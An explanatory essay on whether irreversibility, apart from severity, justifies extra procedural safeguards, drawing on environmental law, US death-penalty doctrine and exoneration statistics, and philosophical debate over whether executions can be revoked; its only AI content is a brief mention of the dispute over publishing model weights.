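# Irreversibility as a Reason for Extra Safeguards, from Executions to the Release of AI Model Weights

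## What separates an irreversible outcome from a severe one

An outcome is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state, or can do so only at a prohibitive cost or after a very long time. Lawmakers, courts, regulators and some companies treat this as a reason for extra safeguards. American courts give defendants facing the death penalty procedural protections that defendants facing prison do not get. American federal agencies must report on permanent commitments of resources before they build a road through wild country or license a nuclear power plant. AI developers disagree about whether to publish a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), partly because they cannot recall weights once others have copied them. The harm people fear in these decisions is usually severe as well as permanent, so severity alone might explain the extra care, which leaves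 open whether permanence is a reason in itself.

Some severe outcomes can be reversed, and some irreversible ones are minor. A patient with a burst appendix may come close to dying and be back at work within two months. A bank that wrongly freezes a family's accounts can leave them unable to pay for rent or food, but it can repair most of that harm by releasing the money and covering the losses. In contrast, a patient who loses a healthy wisdom tooth to a dentist's mistake never gets it back but soon stops thinking about it, and someone who deletes the only copy of a blurred holiday photograph has done permanent damage that hardly matters. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) is the source of the tooth example, and remarks that the loss is irreversible but gives nobody a reason for special precautions.

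### Severity, irrevocable acts and remedies

Severity is how bad an outcome is when it occurs, before any repair. By this definition, a burst appendix is far more severe than a lost tooth, even though the patient recovers from the appendix and the tooth is gone for good. The definition leaves out repair, artificial as that looks, because otherwise a harm's permanence would already be part of its severity and we couldn't ask what permanence adds.

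An irrevocable act is one that the person who did it cannot take back, whether or not its effects can be reversed. A shopkeeper who posts the wrong price list to a customer cannot unpost it, but can correct the mistake with a phone call the next morning. An act that can be revoked may also have irreversible effects. A ministry can withdraw a logging permit at any time, but if loggers have already felled the last stand of a rare tree, withdrawing the permit won't bring it back.

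After people find a mistake, they can remedy it by stopping the harm, restoring what the victim lost, or compensating for the loss. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier position, or when what can be done is not enough. He adds in passing that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. But somebody must first find the mistake, and if nobody does, the victim of a reversible harm is no better off than the victim of an irreversible one.

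### Whether every loss is irreversible

Sunstein himself raises the objection that every loss is permanent, because time runs in one direction. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he never gets the afternoon back. If the government delays an oil project in Alaska by five years, the oil does not arrive when it otherwise would have. Even where divorce is easy, a couple who divorce cannot undo the years they were married.

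He replies that the answer depends on how one describes the act. Suppose a government builds a highway in upstate New York in May. The decision is irreversible if described as "using this land for a highway in May", but reversible if described as "having a highway here", because the government can tear the road up. People who worry about irreversibility in environmental policy have the second kind of description in mind, and they mean large, lasting changes.

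One can push just as hard the other way and say that nothing is irreversible, given enough time, energy and money. Forests regrow and engineers can dismantle dams. Both claims are true in their way and neither is any use for deciding how much procedure a decision needs, because each puts every decision in the same box. Treating irreversibility as a matter of degree gets around both. Three measures do most of the work:

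- the cost of reversal, in money, labour or further harm;
- the time reversal takes, during which people go on living with the loss;
- the share of the original that comes back.

A fire in a university library can cause severe losses, only some of which are irreversible. The university can rebuild the reading room in a few years at a known price and buy most of the printed books again, but it cannot replace the manuscripts.

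Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, proposes a similar scale, which runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as its absolute end. His variables are how long the impacts last, what revoking them costs, and whether something else can substitute for what was lost. Whether a substitute will do depends on what people valued. Another copy of a textbook will satisfy a reader who wants its contents, but not a family that wants its grandfather's annotated copy. Two people can therefore both be right about the facts of the same fire and still disagree about how much of the loss the university has reversed.

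Measuring irreversibility by time also means choosing a period. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) screened 996 scientific articles and found 91 that made substantive use of the terms, about three quarters of which gave no definition. It found two senses in use. In the relative sense, a change is irreversible within some period that matters to people and may be reversible beyond it. In the categorical sense, no reversal is possible. The paper's examples are extinction, total collapse and heavy water pollution, though the last looks out of place, since people do clean up rivers. The relevant period varies widely. Two influential studies of climate tipping points use both a "political time horizon" of less than a century and an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A loss that takes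 three centuries to mend is reversible on the longer horizon but permanent for everyone now alive, so anyone who calls a harm irreversible should say over what period and for whom.

### Lost flexibility and lost uniqueness

Even if we accept that irreversibility comes in degrees, it is still unclear why it should matter. Sunstein finds two ideas behind the word, and they lead to different conclusions.

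The first conception of irreversibility comes from economics and concerns flexibility. A decision-maker who takes an irreversible step can no longer act on what she learns later. The benefit of keeping the choice open until she knows more is called option value, and economists can calculate it. Sunstein gives marriage as an example. Where law or custom makes divorce difficult, people have reason to do far more to keep their freedom before marrying than they would if divorce were easy. He interprets narrow court rulings the same way. Judges who decide only the case in front of them leave lower courts and litigants with the burden of working out the rest, but remain free to decide the next case differently. On this conception, irreversibility justifies giving something up to keep a choice open. How much is worth giving up depends on how much anyone can expect to learn, and it falls to nothing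 if no new information is coming.

Sunstein acknowledges that precautions can be irreversible too. A power company that spends money on cutting emissions cannot get the money back, and a country that turns from coal to nuclear energy takes on other lasting risks. He concludes that policymakers often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and must compare the size and likelihood of the losses on each side. Flexibility is also not always worth having. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast to give up his freedom to act, and the framers of a constitution give up some future freedom on purpose. Knowing that a step is irreversible is therefore not enough to tell whether caution favors taking it or avoiding it.

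The second idea comes from environmental ethics. When people mourn an extinct species, they mean that something unique and irreplaceable is gone, not only that the loss is large or that they would have liked to wait. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable, meaning that people do not value them on the same scale as money or as one another. Sunstein cautions that this does not make them infinitely valuable. People trade such goods off all the time, and will give up some things, but not everything, to protect a beach or keep up a friendship.

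Uniqueness and permanence are separate properties, though, since a stolen painting can be returned and a burned banknote can be replaced. Once a permanent loss has happened, compensation is the only one of the three remedies left, and it works badly when the thing lost was unique, because money does not measure that loss. This seems to be a real difference between losing a species and losing a factory. But Sunstein says that the second conception does not point to any particular approach. It concerns how officials should think about certain losses, and does not require them to meet a higher standard of proof.

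### The Rio Declaration and the National Environmental Policy Act

Drafters of environmental law have mostly listed severity and irreversibility together without saying how they relate. The precautionary principle holds that officials may act against a threat before science has settled how real it is. Preston (2017), in *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle*, traces its emergence as a legal principle to West Germany in the 1970s. Its best-known statement, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Where such threats exist, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

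Read literally, "serious or irreversible damage" includes permanent damage that is trivial, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth. Sunstein resists that reading. He argues that a tiny permanent change in global temperature would not justify expensive precautions if it did little harm, and suggests that, at first glance, irreversibility is an "amplifier" of harm that is already significant.

In 2006, an Australian court applied the phrase "serious or irreversible damage" to a mobile phone base station that the telephone company Telstra wanted to build in Cheltenham, a suburb of Sydney. The local council had refused permission because residents feared the radiation. According to a case summary by UNEP (2006), the United Nations' environment programme, the court found that the emissions met the public health standard. With no threat of serious or irreversible damage, the precautionary principle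 did not apply, and Telstra won. The judge, the same Brian Preston, treated reversibility as a matter of degree. A summary by the law firm Clayton Utz gives some of the factors he listed for assessing a threat, including whether the impacts are reversible, how long reversal would take, how difficult and expensive it would be, and how persistent and manageable the impacts are.

The US National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to publish a detailed statement before a major action. Under the older text, which survives in the notes to GovInfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the statement had to list "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that the action would involve. Congress rewrote the clause in 2023, and the current version, in PolicyRisk's *Title 42 The Public Health and Welfare*, refers to "Federal resources", which appears narrower.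 Unavoidable adverse effects are a separate item, so an agency has to report an irretrievable commitment even if it expects the commitment to do little damage. The duty is only to report, and the agency may go ahead once it has published an adequate statement.

That makes the timing of the statement important. In a 1989 case about a statement of this kind, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that officials are reluctant to tear down a project they have half built. Sunstein reports Breyer's conclusion that a court deciding whether to halt work should take this risk into account. The government can still abandon a half-built port, but officials become less and less likely to do so, and the decision to build becomes harder to reverse while the case is in court.

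### The kinds of added procedure

"Extra safeguards" can mean several things, and they do different jobs. Added procedure is whatever a decision gets beyond what similar decisions get:

- A higher standard of proof, the standard being how probable a claim must be before a decision-maker may act on it.
- Independent review, in which a second person or body checks the decision before it takes effect.
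- Compulsory delay, during which nobody may carry the decision out. A court imposes one when it grants a preliminary injunction, an order that freezes matters until the judges can hear the full case.
- Staging, in which people carry out the decision in steps, each of which can be the last if problems appear.
- A shifted burden of proof, so that the person who wants to act must show that the act is safe, where normally an objector would have to show that it is dangerous.

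Each of these safeguards has drawbacks. A higher standard of proof mostly trades one kind of mistake for another, because a decision-maker who needs more evidence before acting will more often fail to act when she should have. Delay can do permanent damage too. American courts of appeals once presumed that environmental harm was irreparable and readily granted injunctions, but they made an exception where the injunction would itself cause such harm. For example, if closing a logging road kept foresters from removing diseased trees, the infection would spread through the forest. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption altogether in 1987, though it observed that environmental injury is "often permanent or at least of long duration".

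### Holding severity fixed

We can test whether irreversibility justifies extra safeguards by holding severity fixed, changing only how reversible the outcome is, and asking whether the right procedure changes. Marriage is close to a natural experiment. A bad marriage is about as miserable on any given day whether or not the law allows divorce, yet a longer engagement makes sense where divorce is not allowed.

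A small calculation shows why. Suppose an agency gets 5 decisions in every 100 wrong, and each mistake does 100 units of harm when it happens. If nobody can repair the harm, the expected loss is 5 units per decision. Now suppose that officials later discover 60% of the mistakes, and that for 5 units they can restore 80 of the 100 lost. On average they recover 0.6 × (80 − 5) = 45 units per mistake, which leaves 55, and the expected loss falls to 2.75 units per decision. In general the expected loss is

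*p* × [*S* − *d*(*rS* − *c*)]

where *p* is the chance of a mistake, *S* its severity, *d* the chance that somebody discovers it, *r* the share that a remedy restores and *c* the cost of the remedy. Say a second review would halve the error rate and costs 2 units per decision. It saves 2.5 units where harm is permanent and 1.375 where harm is reparable, so the agency should pay for it in the first case and not in the second. Severity was 100 throughout. If *d* is zero, the difference disappears, however good the remedy looks on paper.

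Irreversibility can therefore change which procedure is right, but here it did so only by raising expected harm. The weaker of two common claims is that irreversibility matters for this reason. Option value also falls under the weaker claim, since keeping a choice open helps only because later knowledge leads to better results on average. The stronger claim is that irreversibility matters in itself, so a permanent loss calls for more procedural safeguards even after decision-makers have counted all of its expected harm.

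Testing the stronger claim requires comparing the reparable mistake, which does 55 units of harm after remedies, with a permanent one that also does 55 units of harm and is equally likely to occur. Someone who accepts only the weaker claim should want the same procedure for both, provided nobody would learn anything by waiting. Someone who still wants more procedure for the permanent mistake holds the stronger claim. Sunstein's second conception is the most likely support for the stronger claim, but a defender of that conception could fairly object that if a unique loss and a reparable one share no common scale, assigning 55 units to both is unjustified.

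## Death sentences in the United States courts

For half a century, American judges have held that courts must take more care before sentencing someone to death than to prison, because death is unlike any other punishment. Lawyers call this the "death is different" doctrine. Execution is the most severe punishment American courts impose, and it cannot be reversed if the court was wrong. Either fact could explain the extra care, and the judges who developed the doctrine disagreed about which one did.

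### Finality and severity in the opinions of 1972 and 1976

The doctrine rests on the Eighth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), five of the nine Supreme Court justices voted to strike down the death penalty as the states then applied it. All nine wrote separate opinions, so the ruling has no single rationale.

Justice William Brennan treated finality as part of the severity of death as a punishment. "The only explanation for the uniqueness of death is its extreme severity", he wrote, and he attributed that severity to pain, finality and "enormity". His examples, though, show how finality can matter separately from severity. He compared death with expatriation, the loss of citizenship, which also destroys a person's standing in organized society, though an expatriate may one day regain it. He also pointed out that the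 Supreme Court sometimes applies a new rule to old cases. Prisoners whose convictions broke the rule can then get relief, but for those already executed, "the finality of death precludes relief". Economists would describe this as a loss of option value, because courts keep learning and an execution prevents them from using what they learn.

In *Furman v. Georgia*, Justice Potter Stewart first called death "unique in its total irrevocability", then separately added that it gives up on rehabilitation and renounces "all that is embodied in our concept of humanity". He based his vote, however, on how randomly death sentences were imposed, which he compared to lightning. Justice Thurgood Marshall came closest to arguing from the risk of mistakes. VanCleave (2023) recounts in *The Illusion of Heightened Standards in Capital Cases* that Marshall warned that juries send innocent people to death row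 even though prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. He also warned that proving innocence after a conviction "is almost impossible", though it is no easier for someone serving a life sentence.

Four years later the Court allowed the death penalty to return under new procedures, upholding Georgia's revised law in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976). Stewart and two colleagues wrote in that case that death differs from other punishments in both severity and irrevocability. On the same day, in *Woodson v. North Carolina*, the same three justices struck down a law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. According to the prosecution, James Woodson had waited in a car with a rifle while two accomplices robbed a shop and one of them shot the cashier. Woodson received the mandatory death sentence, while two of the other robbers, who had testified for the prosecution,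 pleaded guilty to lesser crimes.

In their decisive comparison in *Woodson*, Stewart, Powell and Stevens wrote that death, "in its finality", differs more from life imprisonment than a 100-year term does from "one of only a year or two". From this they inferred a greater need for "reliability" in deciding that death is the right punishment. A century in prison is vastly more severe than a year, so ranking the difference between death and life imprisonment above that gap, with finality as the only reason, comes close to saying that finality matters in itself. But they did not defend the ranking. They also concluded that whoever sets the sentence must consider the individual defendant, a safeguard that does more to pick the right penalty than to discover an innocent person.

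Later opinions mostly cite both grounds. By 1984, according to Justice John Paul Stevens, every member of the Court had written or joined an opinion that called death different because of its "severity and irrevocability". Abramson (2004), in *Death-is-Different Jurisprudence and the Role of the Capital Jury*, separates the two, linking finality to the fear of error, whether in the verdict or in an unfair sentencing hearing, and severity to the denial of the convict's humanity. The two grounds call for different safeguards, and capital procedure has some of each. Defendants need appeals, lawyers and time to look for new evidence because nobody can correct a mistake after an execution, and courts need ways to reserve the punishment for the worst offenders because it is so severe.

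### What a capital defendant gets

Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) report in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* that about 95% of felony convictions in the United States come from plea bargains, in hearings where nobody presents evidence, and that most convicted defendants never have a lawyer again. Capital cases, by contrast, almost always go to a jury. The American Bar Association's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, call for a defense team of at least two lawyers, an investigator and a specialist who researches the defendant's life. Since 1980, judges have also had to let jurors convict of a lesser, noncapital crime where the law offers one, so that jurors don't have to choose between a capital conviction and an acquittal.

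If the jury convicts, a second trial decides only the sentence. Before *Furman*, states could have jurors decide guilt and punishment together, with no guidance on who should be sentenced to death, and the Supreme Court upheld this practice as late as 1971. Under the Georgia law the Court approved in *Gregg*, a jury could impose death only if it found at least one of ten listed aggravating factors, such as killing for money. In most places that have the death penalty, a single holdout juror can now prevent a death sentence.

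At this second trial the defense presents mitigation, which is any evidence in favor of sparing the defendant's life. In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that sentencers must be free to consider "any aspect of a defendant's character or record", as well as the circumstances of the offense. An Ohio law had prevented the trial court from considering that Sandra Lockett had not meant anyone to die and had played a smaller part in the crime than others. Later rulings let each juror decide which mitigating evidence to believe and how much weight to give it.

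The law thus restricts the reasons for choosing death and leaves the reasons for choosing life almost open. *Preserving Precedent on Capital Mitigation*, an essay by a law professor at DePaul University, defends this imbalance as a safeguard that makes juries err on the side of life. Justice Antonin Scalia thought it incoherent. In a separate opinion in *Walton v. Arizona* (1990), he complained that the Court had forbidden the discretion to sentence to death, then renamed it the discretion not to sentence to death and required it. The essay answers that wrongly sparing and wrongly condemning someone are different kinds of mistake, so the rules need not treat them alike. That answer is reasonable, but it applies equally whether a wrongful death sentence is worse because it is more severe or because it is final.

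Finality and severity lead to different conclusions about one kind of mitigation, the residual doubt a juror may have even when convinced beyond a reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court has ruled that residual doubt is not a proper mitigating factor because it concerns neither the defendant's character and record nor the circumstances of the crime. If capital procedure is meant to avoid mistakes that nobody can correct, this seems backwards, because residual doubt is the best reason to choose the penalty that leaves time to find a mistake. Jurors seem to agree. Gross and colleagues report that, in interviews with former capital jurors, lingering doubt about guilt was the strongest available predictor of a life sentence.

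An appeals court reviews every death sentence, and almost all go through several rounds, first in state courts and then in federal courts. With few exceptions, prisoners have a lawyer for as long as they are on death row. When the reviews are over, they can ask a governor or the president for clemency.

The standard of proof in a capital murder trial is the same as in any other criminal trial. In civil cases, such as those that end parental rights, the Supreme Court requires more procedure when a person stands to lose more. But in *Medina v. California* (1992), itself a capital case, the Court refused to apply that approach to criminal trials. Any general requirement of extra care in capital cases therefore has to come from the Eighth Amendment.

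### How many people on death row are innocent

Samuel Gross, a law professor at the University of Michigan, and three co-authors tried to measure how often this procedure still leaves an innocent person sentenced to death. They followed all 7,482 people sentenced to death in American courts between January 1973 and December 2004.

| Status at the end of 2004 | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
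| Executed | 943 | 12.6% |
| Died on death row of other causes | 298 | 4.0% |
| Still on death row | 3,449 | 46.1% |
| Moved off death row but not exonerated | 2,675 | 35.8% |
| Exonerated | 117 | 1.6% |

The 1.6% in the last row is too low to serve as an error rate. Exonerations took about ten years on average, and many of the prisoners had arrived on death row only a year or two before the count. Thousands more had left death row for a prison term, and few people kept examining their cases after that.

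Gross and colleagues dealt with this by borrowing survival analysis from medicine, where researchers face a similar problem with patients who join a trial late or drop out early. Their method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, goes through the years after conviction and asks at each point what share of the prisoners still under threat of execution left because of an exoneration. If *e*₁ of *n*₁ prisoners leave this way at the first such point, *e*₂ of *n*₂ at the next, and so on, the estimated chance of exoneration by the *k*th point is

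1 − (1 − *e*₁/*n*₁)(1 − *e*₂/*n*₂)…(1 − *e*ₖ/*n*ₖ)

A prisoner who dies, has the sentence reduced to life or reaches the end of the study drops out of *n*. An exoneration counts only if the legal proceedings that led to it began while the prisoner was on death row, which was true of 107 of the 117 exonerations.

An estimated 4.1% of people sentenced to death in the United States would be exonerated within 21.4 years of conviction if all of them stayed under threat of execution (95% confidence interval, 2.8% to 5.2%). The study treats this as a conservative estimate of the share who are innocent, so the usual summary is that at least one in 25 people sentenced to death did not commit the crime.

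Treating the 4.1% estimate as a minimum depends on some judgment calls. The estimator assumes that prisoners who leave death row are as likely to be innocent as those who stay. In fact, executed prisoners are probably less likely to be innocent and resentenced prisoners more likely, because courts and governors try to avoid executing people who may be innocent and often move them to life sentences instead. To see how much this matters, the researchers assumed that no executed prisoner would have been exonerated. Allowing for executions and resentencing, a prisoner's chance of exoneration within 21.4 years was 2.2%, and 48.3% of prisoners would have been resentenced by then. The total still comes to 4.1% if resentenced prisoners would have been 1.77 times as likely as the average to be exonerated had they stayed on death row (2.2 + 1.77 × 2.2 × 0.483 ≈ 4.1). The researchers consider a factor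 of two reasonable, but they did not measure it.

Exoneration is also an imperfect proxy for innocence. If one in ten of the exonerated prisoners was guilty, the estimate falls to 3.7%, and if one in five was, it falls to 3.3%. However, the calculation treats as guilty all 216 prisoners who had been on death row for more than 21.4 years, which would make the estimate too low if any were innocent. None of these adjustments changes the estimate's order of magnitude.

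The number of known exonerations has kept rising. The Death Penalty Information Center, whose list the study used, counted 144 in 2014. *Preserving Precedent on Capital Mitigation* cites an Innocence Project tally of at least 200 by April 2025.

### What happens when the threat of execution ends

In the same data, Gross and colleagues found that prisoners whose death sentences had been replaced with life in prison were exonerated at about one eighth of the rate of those still under threat of execution (a ratio of 0.131, with an interval of 0.064 to 0.266). Their convictions still stood, and the new sentence changed neither the evidence against them nor their guilt or innocence. By the end of 2004, more than a third of everyone in the study had moved to a prison term, but only 10 of the 117 exonerations came from that group.

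Some of the drop may have occurred because the prisoners with the most obvious claims won their cases while still on death row, leaving weaker claims behind. But if courts tend to resentence the people they have doubts about, the resentenced group should contain more innocent people, which makes the drop more striking. The more likely cause is that people stop investigating once a prisoner leaves death row. Advocates put their effort into prisoners who may die, and judges and other officials are more willing to listen in those cases.

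This is good evidence that the threat of execution causes scrutiny, but it does not show whether the cause is the finality of execution or its severity. A life sentence is both less severe and less final than death, so both change at once when a prisoner leaves death row. The timing of the scrutiny might separate the two. A death sentence is as severe in its second year as in its twelfth, but the opportunity to correct a mistake runs out as the execution date approaches. Gross and colleagues think it likely that the search for errors becomes more painstaking near the end, which would point to finality, but they do not measure this.

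The drop also makes a reversible punishment less valuable. A wrongful life sentence is better than a wrongful execution partly because someone may find the mistake and release the prisoner. An innocent prisoner who leaves death row is no longer in danger of execution but, on these figures, loses most of the chance of release. Many other people convicted of capital murder never get the extra scrutiny, because juries and judges choose death for fewer than half of them (31% in New Jersey and 49% in Missouri, in studies that the paper cites). The error rate should be higher among those they spare, since jurors with doubts tend to choose life. Lawyers and courts therefore give the least scrutiny to the prisoners they could still release.

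### Heightened reliability in the lower courts

VanCleave, who directs a criminal defense clinic at the University of Connecticut, reviewed state and federal rulings that mention the requirement of heightened reliability in death penalty cases. She found that courts regularly recite the requirement but then apply the same test they would use in any other criminal case.

Some courts have said openly that heightened scrutiny of death sentences does not change the legal standard. In 1991, the Mississippi Supreme Court listed several ways in which it was more generous to capital defendants, such as considering the combined effect of small errors that would not matter individually. In the next paragraph, it said that no rule becomes more favorable to a defendant because he faces death, and that "any contrary thought may be safely branded error". Washington's highest court explained that heightened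 scrutiny means reading the record more carefully but "does not raise the standard of review". Dustin Honken, whom the federal government executed in 2020, had brought 21 claims before a federal judge in Iowa. The judge rejected them all, apparently on ordinary tests, and then declared that his sentences survived the heightened standards too.

Other courts have used the requirement against defendants. At a federal sentencing hearing, prosecutors may use evidence that the normal rules would exclude. Lezmond Mitchell argued that these looser rules made his death sentence unreliable, but a federal appeals court answered that reliability calls for "more evidence, not less". He too was executed in 2020. VanCleave accepts that people can disagree about whether looser rules make a jury more accurate, but she objects that the judges used a protection meant for the defendant to help the prosecution.

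She does not claim that capital defendants are worse off than others overall. She argues that the pattern arose because the Supreme Court told lower courts to be more careful without telling them how. A criminal trial involves at least fifty separate due process protections, many with their own tests, and the Court adjusted only a handful for capital cases.

This is compatible with an eightfold difference in exoneration rates, because a death sentence brings lawyers, repeated hearings and years of delay, which can turn up mistakes even when the legal tests stay the same. Louisiana, for example, sentenced John Thompson to death in 1985. Shortly before his scheduled execution, an investigator still working for his defense found a laboratory report that helped to clear him. A court first reduced his sentence to life. He won a new trial only after a further appeal, and was acquitted in 2003.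 DNA tests after conviction accounted for only 18 of 142 death row exonerations, so most of the others must have depended on slower investigation and appeals like these.

### Whether the safeguards prevent wrongful executions

The law professors Carol Steiker and Jordan Steiker go further than VanCleave. In *Courting Death* (2016) and earlier work, which VanCleave draws on heavily, they argue that the Supreme Court's regulation has done more to make executions look legitimate than to make them accurate. The rules are complicated enough to give the public and officials in the system "false or exaggerated faith" that someone is preventing abuses, but much of a capital case remains as unregulated as before.

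Some officials have cited legal safeguards when defending the death penalty. State legislators who oppose abolition have said that "super due process" makes wrongful executions less of a worry. When William Barr, then attorney general, announced in 2019 that federal executions would resume, he said each of the five men chosen had been convicted after "a full and fair proceeding". Layers of review can also weaken one another if the people at each stage trust the others to catch mistakes. The Supreme Court recognized that danger in 1985, when it overturned a death sentence because a prosecutor had played down the jury's responsibility for it.

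The public seems less confident in the safeguards. In a Pew survey that VanCleave cites, 78% of respondents saw some risk that an innocent person would be put to death, and only 21% thought the safeguards adequate. Yet the procedures have stopped many executions. For sentences imposed between 1973 and 1995, courts overturned more than two thirds of the death judgments they reviewed. The researchers who compiled that figure took it as a sign of how often capital trials go wrong. A defender of the system can also take it as a sign that review works, and both readings can be true.

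Defenders of the death penalty emphasize this scrutiny. In *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006), Scalia wrote that executions take so many years because capital cases get especially close attention at every level, and he put the error rate for American criminal convictions at 0.027%. Gross and colleagues call that number silly because it comes from dividing the known exonerations, nearly all in murder and rape cases, by all felony convictions, including those for drug possession and car theft, where hardly anyone looks for mistakes. During the federal executions of 2020 and 2021, government lawyers made a more careful version of the argument by listing the appeals each prisoner had already lost. The Supreme Court let all thirteen executions go ahead.

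Gross's own study provides the defenders' best evidence. If the people executed were innocent as often as those sentenced to death, the United States would have executed more than 50 innocent people in 35 years. Gross and colleagues do not believe that happened, because courts and governors tend to take the doubtful cases off death row first. But they think it almost certain that several of the 1,320 people executed since 1977 were innocent. The safeguards appear to prevent many wrongful executions, largely by leaving innocent people in prison for life instead.

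The Supreme Court has recently cut back safeguards in capital cases. In *United States v. Tsarnaev* (2022), it upheld the death sentence of one of the Boston Marathon bombers, who said his older brother had dominated him, although the trial judge had kept jurors from hearing evidence that the brother had earlier murdered three men. In a footnote, Justice Clarence Thomas noted the view that the Eighth Amendment governs which punishments are allowed, not the process for imposing them. If the Court adopted that view, the doctrine that death sentences require extra safeguards would lose its constitutional basis, whether it rests on severity or finality. Finality justifies a late hearing for new evidence more directly than any other safeguard in a capital case, but two other rulings from 2022, *Shinn v. Ramirez* and *Brown v. Davenport*, made it harder for prisoners to challenge their convictions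 in federal court after their appeals. Many now cannot get a court to look at new evidence.

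## Whether an execution is irrevocable in a way that prison is not

In 1868 the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who supported the death penalty, admitted that one argument against it had weight. If a court puts an innocent person to death, he said, "the mistake can never be corrected". Cholbi quotes the passage in *Capital Punishment*, and philosophers still defend versions of what they now call the irrevocability argument:

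1. Courts sometimes punish innocent people, or punish guilty people more than they deserve.
2. A legal institution owes a remedy to anyone it wrongly punishes.
3. A state can remedy a wrongful prison sentence but not a wrongful execution.
4. So a state should not execute people if another penalty would serve much the same purposes.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, given the estimate by Gross and colleagues that at least one in 25 people sentenced to death in the United States is innocent. Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Philosophers in this debate call a punishment irrevocable when nobody can remedy it afterwards. This test is stricter than asking whether the punishment can be undone, since nobody can undo either an execution or time already spent in prison.

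Yost (2011), in *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment*, points out that the third premise requires a sense of "irrevocable" that covers every execution but not ordinary imprisonment. If prison is irrevocable too, the argument also supports closing the prisons, which few opponents of the death penalty want. If even a few executions can be remedied, supporters can propose keeping the penalty for those cases, and will then argue that the case before the court is one of them.

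### Michael Davis's reply

The philosopher Michael Davis attacked the third premise in 1984. He distinguished two senses in which a state might revoke a punishment. Absolute revocation would put the person back exactly where she was before. No state can do this for the dead, or for prisoners, since a month in prison changes a life in ways that nobody can undo. Substantial revocation means making up for the wrong. By Davis's test, a state achieves this if it does everything it can to compensate the person and the compensation is far from negligible, or if it does enough that the person would say "that would make it worth it".

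Prison passes the second half of the test at least some of the time. Yost says that he would gladly accept two days of wrongful imprisonment for $100,000 and a prominent public announcement of his innocence. A trivial payment after twenty years would be an insult. Davis argued that execution can pass too, because officials can still change the dead person's legal status from guilty to innocent and pay compensation to the estate. Anyone who objects that this is too late is assuming that people can only be compensated while they are alive, and Davis thought that assumption needed an argument.

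The first half of his test looks too generous, though. A state that can do very little for someone it has killed could do that little and claim to have revoked the punishment. The victim's interest is in how much he gets back, however hard the state tries.

Davis accepted that a mistaken execution is harder to correct than a mistaken prison sentence. He thought compensation can make up for less after an execution, but that the main difference is how long a mistake can still be corrected. He proposed restating the argument in terms of a difference of degree rather than kind, so that fallible beings should not, all else equal, use a penalty if another would make errors more likely to be corrected.

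### Posthumous harm and benefit

Davis's argument requires that something can benefit a person who is already dead. Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, has the impression that most people would say this is impossible. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus went further and argued that death itself does not harm the person who dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) describes his case for that view as perhaps the most influential. After death, nobody seems to be there to receive a benefit, and if the person receives it while still alive, the benefit seems to work backwards in time.

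George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg developed the best-known answer. Pitcher imagined a philosopher who spends his life on a great system and dies before publishing it. In one version the world admires the book, and in the other a spiteful neighbor burns the manuscript. Pitcher thought it obvious that the philosopher is worse off in the second version, and that the neighbor harms the man as he was when alive, since no one can harm the dust in his grave.

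Pitcher avoided backward causation by defining harm as the defeat of a person's important interests. If a man's son dies in a plane crash thousands of miles away, most people would say that the crash harms the father at once, before he hears about it and without any change in his body or mind. In the same way, the fire makes it true that the philosopher was working on something doomed all along. Yost, writing while Barack Obama was president, adapted another of Pitcher's examples. If an asteroid destroyed the world under Obama's successor, it would already be true during Obama's presidency that he was the second-to-last president, though the asteroid would not have changed him retroactively.

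If events after death can defeat someone's interests, they can also advance them. Davis gave no example, so Yost supplied one. A single father with an incurable disease works two factory jobs to give his daughter a better life than his own. The state executes him for a murder he did not commit, discovers the mistake, clears his name in every media market and pays his daughter a million dollars. He might well have accepted that bargain if someone had offered it.

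James Stacey Taylor objects that the asteroid example proves nothing, because being second-to-last is a position in a sequence and harm is not that kind of property. Walter Glannon holds that a harm has to change someone's body or mind. Yost replies that Glannon assumes this conception of harm just as Pitcher assumes his own, and he regards the question as open. He also thinks Davis's view gets support from Shelly Kagan's distinction between how well a person is doing and how well her life is going. If a businessman dies happy, wrongly believing that his wife loved him and that his company was thriving, something went wrong with his life even though he felt fine throughout. If so, a life can go better after it has ended, and Yost sees no reason why compensation could not improve a life in this way.

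The theory is more plausible than it first sounds, but in practice it gives Davis less support than he needs. The father was already dying and cared about one thing, which money could buy. A healthy man of 25 who wanted to see the world would get very little from a check to his cousins. Saranga Sudarshan raises a further difficulty in a footnote to *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment and Active Voluntary Euthanasia* (2021). If execution is acceptable only because of posthumous payments, the state may execute someone only if he has interests that outlive him and that the state may properly advance. It could then execute a convict with a daughter but not one with nobody, regardless of what either man did.

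### Control over one's life

Yost's own answer to Davis is that compensation is only part of revoking a punishment. If a state paid a wrongly convicted woman a fortune but kept her in her cell, it would not have revoked her sentence. The state must also stop the wrong by correcting her legal status and giving her back control over her life, which Yost defines as the ordinary ability to direct one's actions toward one's own aims. Officials can correct the legal status of someone who has been executed, but they cannot give that person back control. Execution is therefore always irrevocable, even if the dead can be compensated.

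Davis had warned against making too much of "the mere fact of walking about", or of falling asleep in a dingy room with no guards outside. He was thinking of people released after so long in prison that they have lost their friends and skills. Yost accepts that release alone may not be enough for them, and says that the state also owes them therapy, job training and whatever other help they need.

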